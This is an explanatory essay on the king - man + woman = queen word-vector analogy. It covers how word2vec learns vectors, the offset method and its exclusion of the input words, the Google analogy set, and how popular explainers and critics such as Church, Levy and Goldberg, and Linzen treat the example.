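# King minus man plus woman: word-vector analogies in explainers and their critics

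## Word vectors and the 2013 experiments behind the example

A word-vector analogy finds a missing word by adding and subtracting word vectors, the lists of numbers a program uses to represent words. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig published the example in 2013. It has since become standard in introductions to neural networks, where teachers use it to show that directions in a model's vector space carry meaning. Çöltekin (2026) still includes it in the slides for a summer course at the University of Tübingen, alongside Paris - France + Italy = Rome and ducks - duck + mouse = mice. Critics have questioned how the analogy test picks its answer and the choice of which analogies to report.

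The usual notation for an analogy question is a : a* :: b : b*, which reads "a is to a* as b is to b*". The king example is man : woman :: king : queen, where the program has to find the fourth word.

### How a program learns a word vector

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of numbers, learned from text, that represents one word. Google's page for *word2vec*, a program from July 2013, offers ready-made vectors for 3 million words and phrases, with 300 numbers each. Nobody decides in advance what any of the 300 numbers should stand for. If each word had only two numbers, one could plot the whole vocabulary on a sheet of paper, with each word as a point or as an arrow from the centre to that point. The geometry works the same way with 300 numbers, though nobody can draw it.

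The numbers in a word's vector come from the words that appear near it. The crudest method gives each word a list with one entry for every other word in the language and records how often the two occur together. These lists are enormous, noisy and mostly zeros. Older methods compress them, as Peterson, Chen and Griffiths explain in *Parallelograms revisited* (2020). Word2vec instead gets its short lists by prediction.

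In the variant that its developers named skip-gram, the program works through a text one word at a time and tries to predict the words on either side. Suppose the text reads "the king addressed his troops" and the program has reached "king". Every word in the vocabulary has two vectors, one for when it is the current word (v) and one for when it is a neighbour (v′). To get the probability of finding "troops" near "king", the program multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. This total is the dot product. It then compares the total with the totals for all the other words:

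$$p(\text{troops} \mid \text{king}) = \frac{\exp(v'_{\text{troops}} \cdot v_{\text{king}})}{\sum_{w} \exp(v'_{w} \cdot v_{\text{king}})}$$

The numbers start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. As the program processes the text, it repeatedly adjusts the vectors slightly to give the words that actually occurred a higher probability. These adjustments add up across a billion words of news. "King" and "queen" both appear near "throne" and "crown", so their vectors both need large dot products with the same neighbour vectors, and training moves them closer together.

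The sum in the denominator runs over the entire vocabulary, typically between 100,000 and 10 million words, which makes it too slow to compute at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, therefore replaced it with an easier task called negative sampling. For each real neighbour, the program draws a few random words (two to five when the text is large, five to twenty when it is small) and learns to tell the real one from the random ones. Word2vec's other variant, continuous bag-of-words (CBOW), averages the vectors of the surrounding words and predicts the word in the middle. Nobody tells the program in either variant that kings are men or that Paris is a capital.

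### Cosine similarity, offsets and the offset method

To compare two word vectors, researchers usually ignore their lengths and look at the angle between them. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at a right angle, and negative when they point apart:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

On its word2vec page Google lists the nearest neighbours of "france" in one trained model. Spain comes first at 0.68, then Belgium at 0.67 and the Netherlands at 0.65, and Catalonia is tenth at 0.53. (The heading of that column is "Cosine distance", although the higher numbers belong to the closer words.)

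An offset is the difference between two word vectors. Subtracting each number in the vector for "man" from the matching number in the vector for "woman" gives the offset woman minus man, which can be drawn as an arrow from man to woman. If the arrow from king to queen had exactly the same length and direction, adding this offset to the vector for "king" would give the vector for "queen".

Real vectors never match so exactly, and the sum lands on a spot where there is no word. The offset method, which later papers also call 3CosAdd, therefore takes the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the sum:

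$$b^* = \underset{x \in V}{\arg\max}\ \cos(x,\ b - a + a^*)$$

V is the vocabulary, and "arg max" means the x that makes the cosine largest. Before the search, standard code removes the three input words (here man, woman and king) from the possible answers, a step the formula leaves out. This exclusion greatly affects which word is returned.

Church (2016), in *Word2Vec*, a column on why the program had collected so many citations, printed the top ten answers to the king question. Queen leads with a cosine of 0.71. After it come monarch (0.62), princess (0.59), crown prince, prince, kings, queen consort, queens, sultan and, at 0.51, monarchy. Church was only half impressed, since by his count just two of the ten are feminine and singular. (His table marks "queen consort" as masculine, so three would be fairer.)

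The same table shows where the winning score comes from. When all the word vectors have length 1, the cosine in the offset method splits into three ordinary similarities:

$$\cos(x,\ b - a + a^*) = \frac{\cos(x, b) - \cos(x, a) + \cos(x, a^*)}{|b - a + a^*|}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the numerator alone determines the ranking. A candidate ranks high if it is similar to king and woman but dissimilar to man. Using Church's figures for similarity to king, woman and man, in that order, queen scores 0.65 + 0.32 - 0.17 = 0.80 and monarch scores 0.64 + 0.25 - 0.19 = 0.70. The two words are about equally similar to king, but queen ranks higher because it is a little closer to woman and a little further from man. "Kings" is more similar to king than either of them, at 0.71, but its similarity to woman is only 0.06, and it ranks sixth.

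### The parallelogram model of 1973

When the offset from a to a* equals the offset from b to b*, the four points form a parallelogram. Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) proposed this as a model of human analogy in *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, forty years before word2vec. They supposed that people hold concepts as points in a space and solve an analogy by looking for the point that lies in the same direction and at the same distance from b as a* does from a. The coordinates of this "ideal" point are b - a + a*, as in the offset method. In their first illustration, they put eight kinship terms on the corners of a cube, assigned the coordinates by hand, and showed that the ideal point for son : daughter :: uncle : ? is exactly aunt.

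For their actual tests, Rumelhart and Abrahamson used a three-dimensional map of 30 common mammals, which Nancy Henley had derived from people's ratings of how different the animals were from one another. Its axes look like size, ferocity and humanness. The researchers drew animals from the map at random to make analogies such as rat : pig :: goat : ?, and offered 35 students four answers at increasing distances from the ideal point. The nearest answer got 71 per cent of the first choices and the farthest under 5 per cent. In a second experiment, 44 people solved pairs of different analogies that shared an ideal point. Their choices mostly depended on that point and the available answers, and little on which analogy they were solving, though a few problems clearly broke the pattern.

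In the third experiment, the psychologists placed three invented animals, the bof, the dax and the zuk, at empty spots on the map and taught them to 25 people through analogies alone. Those people then rated how different each invented animal was from the real ones. Their average ratings correlated with distance on the map at 0.90 to 0.95, about as well as ratings of real animals did.

The test was easier than the one in 2013. The map came from people's judgements of likeness and covered 30 words from a single domain. The students also picked from a printed list. In the examples Rumelhart and Abrahamson give, the list never includes a word from the question, so the students didn't have to decide whether such a word could be the answer.

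Little work on the parallelogram model followed for decades. Peterson and colleagues mention a handful of applications and a 1993 experiment with the names of occupations, in which a simpler rule predicted people's choices better than the parallelogram. To complete "a is to b as c is to what?", the rule finds whether b or c is closer to a, then looks for a close neighbour of the other. They credit the model's revival to word2vec and to GloVe, a 2014 method that builds vectors from counts of how often words occur together.

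### The king example comes from a recurrent network

The king example comes from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig's *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013), which used vectors from a recurrent neural network language model. Explainers usually credit it to word2vec instead. Migdał (2017), in *king - man + woman is queen; but why?*, introduces it as something word2vec makes possible, and Church calls the analogy the "hook" that got people to download the program.

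A recurrent language model reads a text in order and predicts the next word. At each step it combines the current word with a hidden state, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step, and passes the result through a non-linear function (one whose output is not proportional to its input). The word vectors are the weights that connect each word to the hidden state, and they are a by-product of training the network to predict text. Training these networks was slow. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013), the first word2vec paper, compares its own models with a recurrent network that had taken about eight weeks to train on 320 million words using a single processor.

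Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tested their vectors on grammar and meaning. For grammar, they wrote 8,000 analogy questions, such as "good : better :: rough : ?" and "year : years :: law : ?". With the best vectors, the program answered almost 40 per cent correctly, a good result given that it had to find the one right word in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. For meaning, they used SemEval-2012 Task 2, a public competition in which systems rank word pairs by how well they exemplify a relation. The offset method beat the best earlier systems on this task.

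Neither result includes the king question. The grammar questions contain no gender pairs, and the SemEval task supplies the word pairs, so no program has to search a vocabulary for "queen". King, man, woman and queen appear in the paper as an illustration. The authors claim in the abstract that the sum gives a vector "very close to" queen, but they give neither a cosine for it nor a list of the other words nearby. They describe searching for the word with the greatest cosine similarity to the sum and do not mention removing the input words.

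The wording grew stronger within the year. In the first word2vec paper, Mikolov and colleagues restate the earlier finding, saying that the resulting vector is "closest to the vector representation of the word Queen". This claims more than that the vector is very close to queen, since it could be very close to queen and still closer to another word, such as king. The word2vec page of July 2013 goes back to "close", and Google cites both papers there for the example. Readers who found the analogy on that page, next to the download instructions, could easily take it for a discovery made with word2vec.

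### Word2vec and the Google analogy set

Mikolov and colleagues designed word2vec for speed. Most of the computing in earlier networks went into the non-linear hidden layer, so they removed that layer and accepted a cruder model that could learn from far more text. They also wrote a much broader test of the vectors' quality, the Google analogy set. It has 19,544 questions in 14 categories, five semantic (8,869 questions) and nine syntactic (10,675). For each category, they listed word pairs by hand and then joined pairs to form questions. A list of 68 large American cities and their states, for example, gave about 2,500 questions.

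The original paper reported totals for the two halves of the test. Church later tested the published 300-number vectors, which were trained on Google News, and gave a count and an accuracy for each category. The table uses examples from the original paper and figures from Church, with the five semantic categories listed first.

| Category | Example | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capital cities | Athens : Greece :: Oslo : Norway | 335 | 83% |
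| All capital cities | Astana : Kazakhstan :: Harare : Zimbabwe | 4,695 | 79% |
| Currency | Angola : kwanza :: Iran : rial | 866 | 35% |
| City in state | Chicago : Illinois :: Stockton : California | 2,467 | 71% |
| Man-woman | brother : sister :: grandson : granddaughter | 506 | 85% |
| Adjective to adverb | apparent : apparently :: rapid : rapidly | 992 | 29% |
| Opposite | possibly : impossibly :: ethical : unethical | 812 | 43% |
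| Comparative | great : greater :: tough : tougher | 1,332 | 91% |
| Superlative | easy : easiest :: lucky : luckiest | 1,122 | 87% |
| Present participle | think : thinking :: read : reading | 1,056 | 78% |
| Nationality adjective | Switzerland : Swiss :: Cambodia : Cambodian | 1,599 | 90% |
| Past tense | walking : walked :: swimming : swam | 1,560 | 66% |
| Plural nouns | mouse : mice :: dollar : dollars | 1,332 | 90% |
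| Plural verbs | work : works :: speak : speaks | 870 | 68% |

Gender accounts for 506 of the 19,544 questions, or 2.6 per cent, and these come from only 23 word pairs, each matched with the other 22. The pairs include king and queen as well as man and woman, so the famous question is one of the 506. The semantic questions are mostly about geography, and the two capital-city categories make up 57 per cent of them. The Association for Computational Linguistics' reference page *Google analogy test set (State of the art)* warns that averages over such an unbalanced set could overstate the vectors' accuracy. The imbalance matters little in Church's figures, where accuracy is about 74 per cent over all questions and 71 per cent if each category counts equally. Accuracy varies much more between categories, from 29 per cent for adverbs to 91 per cent for comparatives.

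Church also found that the set's 19,544 questions use only 905 different words, each of which appears in at least two positions. A solver that knows this can search those 905 words and ignore the other 300,000 or so in its vocabulary. In 99.6 per cent of cases, the third word of a question also narrows the fourth down to one or two options. After "Argentina", for example, only "Argentinean" or "peso" can follow. Church wrote a deliberate cheat that used these patterns, and it scored 98.7 per cent. A high score on this set is therefore weaker evidence of general analogical skill than it may seem, though no one suggests that word2vec cheats in this way.

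In the first word2vec paper, Mikolov and colleagues scored answers strictly, accepting only the exact word on their list and counting synonyms as errors. They doubted that any model of this kind could reach 100 per cent. The scoring was lenient in another respect, because they discarded the input words during the search. The paper states this exclusion rule in a parenthesis, but not in the sentence about queen.

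Both new models scored much higher than the recurrent network when all three were trained on the same 320 million words and produced vectors of 640 numbers. Skip-gram scored 55 per cent on the semantic questions and 59 per cent on the syntactic ones, CBOW scored 24 and 64 per cent, and the recurrent network scored 9 and 36 per cent. The king example came from vectors produced by this kind of recurrent network, and it is far from typical of how well they captured meaning. Gender is one of the semantic categories, and its score may well have been higher than 9 per cent, but the paper does not report it separately. With 6 billion words of training text and 1,000 numbers per vector, skip-gram's scores rose to 66 per cent on the semantic questions and 65 per cent on the syntactic ones.

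The same paper lists less familiar analogies, which illustrate the method better than an average score does. Given the pair France and Paris, the vectors correctly match Japan with Tokyo and Florida with Tallahassee. Given Einstein and scientist, they match Picasso with painter and Messi with midfielder. But they also give plutonium as the chemical symbol for uranium, Medvedev as Putin's first name, and tapas as the French counterpart of sushi. The authors put the list's accuracy at about 60 per cent under their exact-match rule. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using just one, raised the accuracy of their best models by about 10 percentage points. This is consistent with the idea that a relation has a rough common direction, and that any single pair, such as man and woman, gives a noisy estimate of it.

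In the second word2vec paper, from October 2013, Mikolov and colleagues extended the method to phrases. They wrote 3,218 further questions about newspapers, sports teams, airlines and company executives, such as Montreal : Montreal Canadiens :: Toronto : Toronto Maple Leafs. A model trained on about 33 billion words answered 72 per cent of them correctly. The introduction claims, much like the claim about queen, that Madrid - Spain + France is closer to Paris "than to any other word vector". Read literally, that includes the vectors for Madrid and France. But Mikolov and colleagues again discarded the input words in the evaluation, so their accuracy figures cannot confirm the claim.

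### What the authors inferred in 2013

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig drew the broadest conclusion from the narrowest test. They wrote that the network had learned the relation of male to female automatically, which is fair in the sense that nobody labelled any word by gender. They also wrote that each relationship has its own characteristic vector offset, but this generalises from a ranking task and from eight patterns of English grammar, on which the method failed more often than it succeeded.

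The first word2vec paper is more practical. Mikolov and colleagues expected vectors that do well on analogies to be useful in machine translation, information retrieval and question answering, and mentioned work in progress on adding facts to knowledge bases automatically. They did not test the link between analogy scores and usefulness on any of these applications.

In the second paper, Mikolov and colleagues offer a rough theory. They write that many linguistic patterns "can be represented as linear translations", which means that one gets from a word to its partner by moving a fixed distance in a fixed direction. They also report that simply adding vectors often works. For example, Russia + river lies close to Volga River. They explain that a skip-gram word vector encodes, on a logarithmic scale, the probabilities of the words around it. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities,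 so the sum of two vectors favours words that are likely to appear near both. They give no comparable argument for subtraction, and so don't explain why king - man + woman should work.

Skip-gram has no non-linear hidden layer, so its vectors might line up neatly only because the model is so simple. Mikolov and his co-authors answered this objection by saying that vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, also improve on the analogy test as the amount of training text grows, "suggesting that non-linear models also have a preference for a linear structure". This was their broadest inference in 2013, since it concerns neural networks in general, but the support for it was thin. They cite the first word2vec paper, but Mikolov's two recurrent networks in its tables learned from the same 320 million words and differ in the length of their vectors (80 numbers against 640), so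 they can't show the effect of more text. The better evidence in that paper comes from another non-linear design, a feedforward network that predicts each word from the several words before it. It answered 23 per cent of the semantic questions with 320 million words of training text, and 34 per cent with 6 billion words and much shorter vectors. Even in that network, though, the word vectors are in a separate linear layer below the non-linear part.

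## How 3Blue1Brown and other explainers present the example

Mikolov and his co-authors treated word vectors as a clue to how neural networks in general store meaning. Many teachers now do the same when they use the king analogy to explain chatbots. *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) is a prominent example. Grant Sanderson makes animated mathematics lessons for his YouTube channel, 3Blue1Brown, and Justin Sun adapted this April 2024 lesson to text. Willison (2024), in *3Blue1Brown*, reported that the channel had over 6 million subscribers that month. A year later, Shen (2025) showed an edited clip on embeddings from the channel in *Lecture 9* of MIT's introductory machine learning course.

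### The embedding passage in Sanderson's lesson

The lesson *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* explains transformers, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector from a large table called the embedding matrix. GPT-3's table has 12,288 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, or about 617 million numbers. Sanderson takes his examples from a simple word-to-vector model rather than GPT-3. In the spoken version of the lesson, but not in the text, he points out that this model is not a transformer.

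He begins by searching for the words whose vectors are closest to "tower", and they are all tower-like. Anyone with the model can repeat this informal measurement. It shows that similar words have nearby vectors, but it doesn't yet show anything about directions.

He uses the king analogy to explain directions. He draws an arrow from man to woman and another between king and queen, and calls the two differences very similar, without giving a number. He presents king minus man plus woman as a way to find an unknown word for a female monarch, but doesn't mention the exclusion rule.

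Sanderson then qualifies this with "At least, kind of." In the model he used, queen lay farther from the sum than the example suggests, but he reports neither the distance nor which word came closest. The second omission matters more, because the closest word can still be far from the sum. In Church's list, queen ranked first at an angle of about 45 degrees.

He explains the gap by saying that "presumably" people don't use "queen" merely as the feminine of "king", but he doesn't test this. (The word also names a chess piece, an insect and a rock band.) The explanation fits his next observation, that family words illustrated the point much better, since a word such as "aunt" has few unrelated uses. Still, he settled on the family words after the royal ones had disappointed him, and he concludes from a few pairs that one direction in the space seems to encode gender. A proper check would fix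 a list of pairs in advance and report all of them.

Viewers can easily drop the caveat "kind of". A page of notes on the video, *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (2026), lists king minus man plus woman as the "classic example" and omits the caveat.

The next analogy is Germany : Italy :: Hitler : Mussolini. Sanderson reports that Italy - Germany + Hitler comes very close to Mussolini, as if some directions stood for being Italian and others for leading an Axis power. A simpler interpretation of the measured closeness is that Mussolini ranks first, as queen does, because it is similar to Hitler and to Italy but not to Germany. That could happen even if the model had no general direction for being Italian. In the video Sanderson adds one of his favourites, Japan : Germany :: sushi : bratwurst, which he says works "in some models".

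The last example is the best evidence in the passage. Sanderson suggests that cats minus cat might be a general direction for plurality. To test this, he takes the dot product of that offset with various singular nouns and with their plurals, and the plurals score consistently higher. The words "one", "two", "three" and "four" also give rising values, as if the dot product measured how plural each word is. The test could have failed, it uses nouns that weren't used to make the offset, and it involves no search, so there are no input words to exclude. However, he doesn't say how many nouns he tried, and a dot product grows with the length of the vectors, so cosine similarity would have been a cleaner measure.

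*Embeddings*, an interactive chapter from 2026, reports nearly the same test on the embedding matrix of a real language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small transformer with 1,024 numbers per token. All six plurals in its list score higher than their singulars. "Dogs" has a cosine of 0.13 with cats minus cat, against -0.05 for "dog", and "ideas" has 0.04 against 0.02 for "idea". The cosines for the number words differ little, from -0.04 for "one" to 0.02 for "five". This transformer therefore also has a plurality direction, but it is much weaker than a viewer of Sanderson's lesson would expect.

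### Computerphile and Quanta

Rob Miles also used real vectors, in a 17-minute video for the YouTube channel Computerphile. TheTVDB's *Vectoring Words (Word Embeddings)* (2020) dates the video to 23 October 2019. In the transcript on VoiceTube, Miles jokes that the law requires every explanation of word embeddings to start with the same example. He uses word2vec vectors trained on Google News and types his queries on camera. Before doing any arithmetic, he checks that "cat" is closer to "dog" (distance 0.23) than to "car" (0.78).

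King - man + woman then gives queen. When he replaces king with boy, he gets girl; father gives mother, and shirt gives blouse. Like Sanderson, he doesn't mention the exclusion rule.

Miles's city examples are more instructive. London - England + Japan gives Tokyo, which looks like a direction from a country to its capital. But the answer for the USA is New York, and for Australia it is Sydney, followed by Melbourne, so Miles decides that the relation must be "largest city" instead. The first query couldn't separate the two readings because London and Tokyo are both the capital and the largest city of their countries. A correct answer to any single analogy, including the king one, doesn't identify the relation that produced it. Miles then tries animal noises, and the vectors do well with a cow and a cat but fail with a fox. Because he leaves the failures in, his viewers get a better idea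 of the method's reliability than they would from a diagram.

Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of*, from 2024, spends only one sentence on the example. It says that king minus man plus woman "roughly equals" queen, and that such feats of word arithmetic have "only enhanced the aura around embeddings". The example helps explain why people find embeddings magical, and most of the article is meant to temper that impression. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google DeepMind, tells the magazine that the features in a learned vector seem to be "a grab bag of stuff". The article also compares embeddings to a map whose coordinates refer only to one another, not to any territory. It leaves readers with more doubt than the two videos do, but it doesn't describe a search or measurement they could use to check the sum.

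### Numbers made to fit

Other teachers start with invented vectors. In his lecture on the properties of word embeddings, Andrew Ng gives each word four numbers, for features such as gender and royalty. Man minus woman and king minus queen are then both roughly -2 for gender and 0 for everything else. He then turns to real vectors of 50 to 1,000 numbers, describes the search for the most similar word without mentioning the exclusion rule, and adds that the method "actually works". He also tells students that published accuracies range from about 30 to 75 per cent, a useful figure that the other explainers leave out.

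*Text into Numbers* has a table of the same type, with scores for being a person, royal, male and a fruit. In that order, the king question becomes:

$$
\underbrace{(0.9,\ 0.9,\ 0.4,\ 0)}_{\text{king}} - \underbrace{(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0.4,\ 0)}_{\text{man}} + \underbrace{(0.9,\ 0.1,\ -0.4,\ 0)}_{\text{woman}} = (0.9,\ 0.9,\ -0.4,\ 0)
$$

The result exactly matches the row for queen because whoever filled in the table gave the two men one score for maleness, the two women another, and the two monarchs the same score for royalty. The calculation shows how the subtraction works, but it is not evidence that a program trained on text arrives at such numbers.

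Five interactive pages from 2026 also draw the analogy as a parallelogram of points on a screen: *Word embeddings (Word2Vec & GloVe)*, indepth.dev's *Word embeddings*, Understanding Data's *Embedding space*, Transformer Math's *Embeddings*, and lesson 6 of an online curriculum, also called *Embeddings*. They differ in whether and when they tell the reader where the points came from.

| Page | How it presents the sum | Where it explains the origin of the numbers |
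|---|---|---|
| indepth.dev | Equal offsets, "exact by construction" | Before the diagram and again in the caption |
| *Text into Numbers* | Matches queen's row exactly | Before the table |
| *Embeddings* (lesson 6) | Exact, by construction | In an "honesty note" directly under the diagram |
| Understanding Data | "lands exactly on queen" | Late in the text, and not in the film's narration |
| *Word embeddings (Word2Vec & GloVe)* | "lands exactly on queen's coordinates" | In the closing summary |
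| Transformer Math | "lands near 'queen'" | Nowhere |

Someone who plays with a diagram and leaves will never see a note at the bottom. An early paragraph of *Word embeddings (Word2Vec & GloVe)* calls the space a toy, but the text further down says "Nobody labeled those axes by hand", and only the summary makes clear that the author placed every point by hand. The film from Understanding Data lasts under two minutes, and a viewer who doesn't scroll down hears only that the sum lands exactly on queen. The caption at Transformer Math is even more misleading. It describes the tidy drawing as "A 2D projection of a high-dimensional embedding space", which suggests real data, but it names no model that the data could have come from.

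An explainer can use real vectors without confusing beginners. GloVe Explorer's *Word Embeddings, from scratch* lets readers try their own sums with a set of GloVe vectors and warns them that not every analogy works. The Qwen chapter, *Embeddings*, prints the ranked results for king minus man plus woman. Queen comes first with a score of 0.578, with the input words excluded. But queen was already the fourth-nearest token to king before any arithmetic, behind two capitalized versions of "King" and the plural "kings", so subtracting man and adding woman moves it up three places. Woman minus man and queen minus king, which diagrams usually draw as parallel arrows, have a cosine of 0.292, or an angle of about 73 degrees.

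### What a flat drawing leaves out

Three points always fit on a flat sheet of paper. With man, woman and king on the sheet, the point king - man + woman falls on it too, at the fourth corner of a parallelogram. Queen generally doesn't. If the vectors have 300 numbers, queen can differ from that corner in 298 further directions for which the paper has no room. The gap between the two is itself a vector:

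$$
e = \text{queen} - (\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman})
$$

A drawing made by projecting the words straight onto a plane shows only the part of e that lies in that plane, so the gap on paper is never larger than the real one. Seen along the direction of e, the gap disappears and the four points form a perfect parallelogram, however far queen is from the corner. Almost any four words, such as "king", "teapot", "Tuesday" and "gravel", form a parallelogram from some viewpoint, so a picture of one proves very little. Sanderson tells his viewers that he chose a three-dimensional slice through the space for his animations, but not how he chose it.

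Understanding Data demonstrates this loss of information well. In its three-dimensional toy space, king and queen are 44 degrees apart. When the film flattens one of the three axes, every queen lands on the same point as her king, and every capital on the same point as its country. A plot of real vectors discards far more. According to the Qwen chapter, *Embeddings*, in a space of 1,024 dimensions the two axes that preserve the most variation typically keep only a few per cent of it. Some popular plots use t-SNE, which bends the space to keep neighbours together and can break up a parallelogram that exists in the original space.

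Flat drawings also give a misleading impression of angles. The two gender arrows in Qwen are 73 degrees apart, which is far from parallel, but they are still clearly related. Their cosine is 0.292, while the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions. By this rough standard, 0.292 is about nine times what chance would produce. On paper, where the same formula gives 0.7, 73 degrees looks close to a right angle, and a reader might conclude that the arrows have nothing in common.

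Hand-placed diagrams also hide the exclusion rule. The sum is king plus the arrow from man to woman, so its distance from king is always the length of that arrow. In *Word embeddings (Word2Vec & GloVe)* the arrow is 2 units long and the sum lands exactly on queen, so queen is nearer than king even without the rule. With trained vectors, queen also lies some distance from the sum, so without the rule either word could be nearer.

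### Why teachers use the example

Teachers who use the analogy mostly want to convey a way of thinking about vectors. Miles explains why a program would replace a word with hundreds of numbers by describing a network that has to complete "I love playing with my pet ___". If the right word is "cat", a prediction of "dog" should get some credit, whereas "car" is simply wrong despite its similar spelling. Distances between vectors can express that difference, which a numbered list of words can't. The king sum then introduces the idea that directions may mean something too, using four words that everyone knows. Ng tells students that analogies may not be the most important application of word embeddings, but that they help convey what embeddings do.

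Sanderson also uses the example to prepare viewers for a later part of the same lesson. There he asks them to imagine the vector for "king" passing through the layers of a transformer until it represents a king who lived in Scotland, murdered his predecessor and is described in Shakespearean language. To follow this, viewers must already accept that moving a vector can change its meaning.

Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, put this to work a week later. Their subject is attention, the step in which a transformer passes information between tokens. The word "mole" has the same vector in every sentence when it comes out of the embedding matrix, whether it means an animal or a unit in chemistry. Attention then computes a second vector from the surrounding words and adds it to the first:

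$$
E' = E + \Delta E
$$

E is the original vector, ΔE is the change and E′ is the result. Similarly, a preceding "Eiffel" should push the vector for "tower" towards Paris and iron, and "miniature" should then push it away from large, tall things. This is the same operation as adding woman minus man to king, except that the network computes what to add from the context.

The transformer gives each token two shorter vectors, a query and a key, to determine which words affect which. A large dot product between one token's query and another's key means that the second token strongly influences the first. Sanderson and Sun use the phrase "a fluffy blue creature", in which the keys of "fluffy" and "blue" match the query of "creature". They say that they made this example up and that the behaviour of real attention is much harder to interpret. In *How might LLMs store facts*, Sanderson and Sun (2024)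 use directions again to explain how a model might store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball.

These later lessons rely only on the idea that some directions carry some meaning, along with a feel for addition and dot products, so they would work even if king - man + woman did not land exactly on queen. The plurality test would introduce all of that about as well. It takes an offset and compares it with new words by dot product, and viewers can check the result themselves without knowing which answers the code has ruled out.

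## What the arithmetic returns when the input words are allowed

Five words with invented vectors are enough to show how the exclusion rule affects the king analogy. The table gives each word's cosine similarity to king and to king - man + woman, which equals (5, 1, -2, 4, 0).

| Word | Vector | Similarity to king | Similarity to king - man + woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (5, -1, -2, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.75 |
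| queen | (5, 1, 2, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| prince | (5, -2, 0, -1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| woman | (0, 1, 0, 2, 5) | -0.03 | 0.24 |
| man | (0, -1, 0, -2, 5) | 0.03 | -0.24 |

The word nearest to king minus man plus woman is king. Standard code removes king, man and woman and returns the nearest remaining word, which is queen. Someone who sees only that output can't tell that the sum is closer to king than to queen.

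The offset, woman minus man, still made a difference. Without it, the same code would have returned "prince", because prince is the nearest word to king and queen is well behind. Adding the offset moved queen past prince but not past king.

Queen ranked first, even though the two gender offsets are far from parallel, because its only competitor was prince. Woman minus man is (0, 2, 0, 4, 0) and queen minus king is (0, 2, 4, 0, 0). Only the second number is nonzero in both, and the cosine between them is 0.2, an angle of about 78 degrees.

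### The sum as three similarities

One can rank the five words without computing the sum by using the three similarities that explained Church's list of answers. Each word's score is its similarity to b, minus its similarity to a, plus its similarity to a*. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, showed that this formula gives the same ranking as the offset method when all vectors have the same length, as they do here. In the five-word example, king ranks first because its similarity to itself is 1. It scores 1.00 - 0.03 - 0.03 = 0.93, while queen scores 0.67 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.73 and prince scores 0.90 - 0.13 - 0.13 = 0.63.

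Levy and Goldberg were more concerned that one large similarity in the formula can outweigh the other two. Their example is London : England :: Baghdad : ?, where the answer should be Iraq. They used count-based vectors, which have one entry for each neighbouring word and position. Each entry measures how much more often the word occurs with that neighbour than chance would predict. Iraq scores 0.206 for its similarity to Baghdad, minus 0.038 for London, plus 0.049 for England, for a total of 0.217. Mosul, another Iraqi city, scores 0.244 - 0.031 + 0.031 = 0.244, so the formula returns Mosul. Because Iraq and England are both countries, Iraq is more similar to England than Mosul is, but that advantage is too small to offset Mosul's greater similarity to Baghdad.

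They therefore proposed multiplying and dividing the similarities instead of adding and subtracting them, a method they named 3CosMul:

$$
b^* = \underset{x}{\arg\max}\ \frac{\cos(x, b)\,\cos(x, a^*)}{\cos(x, a) + 0.001}
$$

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Ratios now matter instead of differences. Iraq is about 1.6 times as similar to England as Mosul is, whereas Mosul is only 1.2 times as similar to Baghdad, and Iraq wins by 0.259 to 0.236. Word2vec vectors can have negative cosines, so for those the authors first rescale every cosine to lie between 0 and 1. (Their printed scores for the same example with word2vec vectors, 0.736 for Iraq and 0.691 for Mosul, match the cosines before rescaling. After rescaling, Mosul would still win, by 0.87 to 0.83.)

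On the Google analogy set, using multiplication instead of addition raised the accuracy of Levy and Goldberg's word2vec vectors from 62.7 to 66.7 per cent, and that of their count-based vectors from 45.1 to 68.2 per cent. The word2vec vectors still gave "Fresno" as a wrong answer 82 times in the city-and-state category. Levy and Goldberg excluded the input words throughout, so these scores don't show how either formula would do if those words were allowed.

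Levy and Goldberg also tested the direction of the offset by itself. This method picks the x that makes x - b as nearly parallel as possible to a* - a, however far x is from b. It answered only 14.5 per cent of the Google questions correctly. For the king question, they explain, it is likely to find something feminine but not necessarily royal. It did better than the offset method on the SemEval task, which supplies the candidate pairs. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig confirmed to Levy and Goldberg that they had used this direction-only method for their SemEval result. They used the offset method only for their grammar questions. In a full vocabulary, the direction of the offset seldom identifies the answer unless the method also gives preference to words close to b.

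### Linzen's baselines

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how much of the method's success comes from closeness to b alone by leaving out parts of the question. He used three sets of word2vec vectors, all trained with skip-gram on the same web pages and English Wikipedia. They differed mainly in whether training used two, five or ten neighbouring words on each side. He then tested the offset method and three simpler baselines on the Google questions, applying the exclusion rule to all four.

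| Method | Looks for the word nearest to | In the king question | Answer in the five-word example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset method | b - a + a* | king - man + woman | queen |
| Ignoring a | b + a* | king + woman | prince |
| Nearest neighbour of b | b | king | prince |
| Opposite direction | b + a - a* | king + man - woman | prince |

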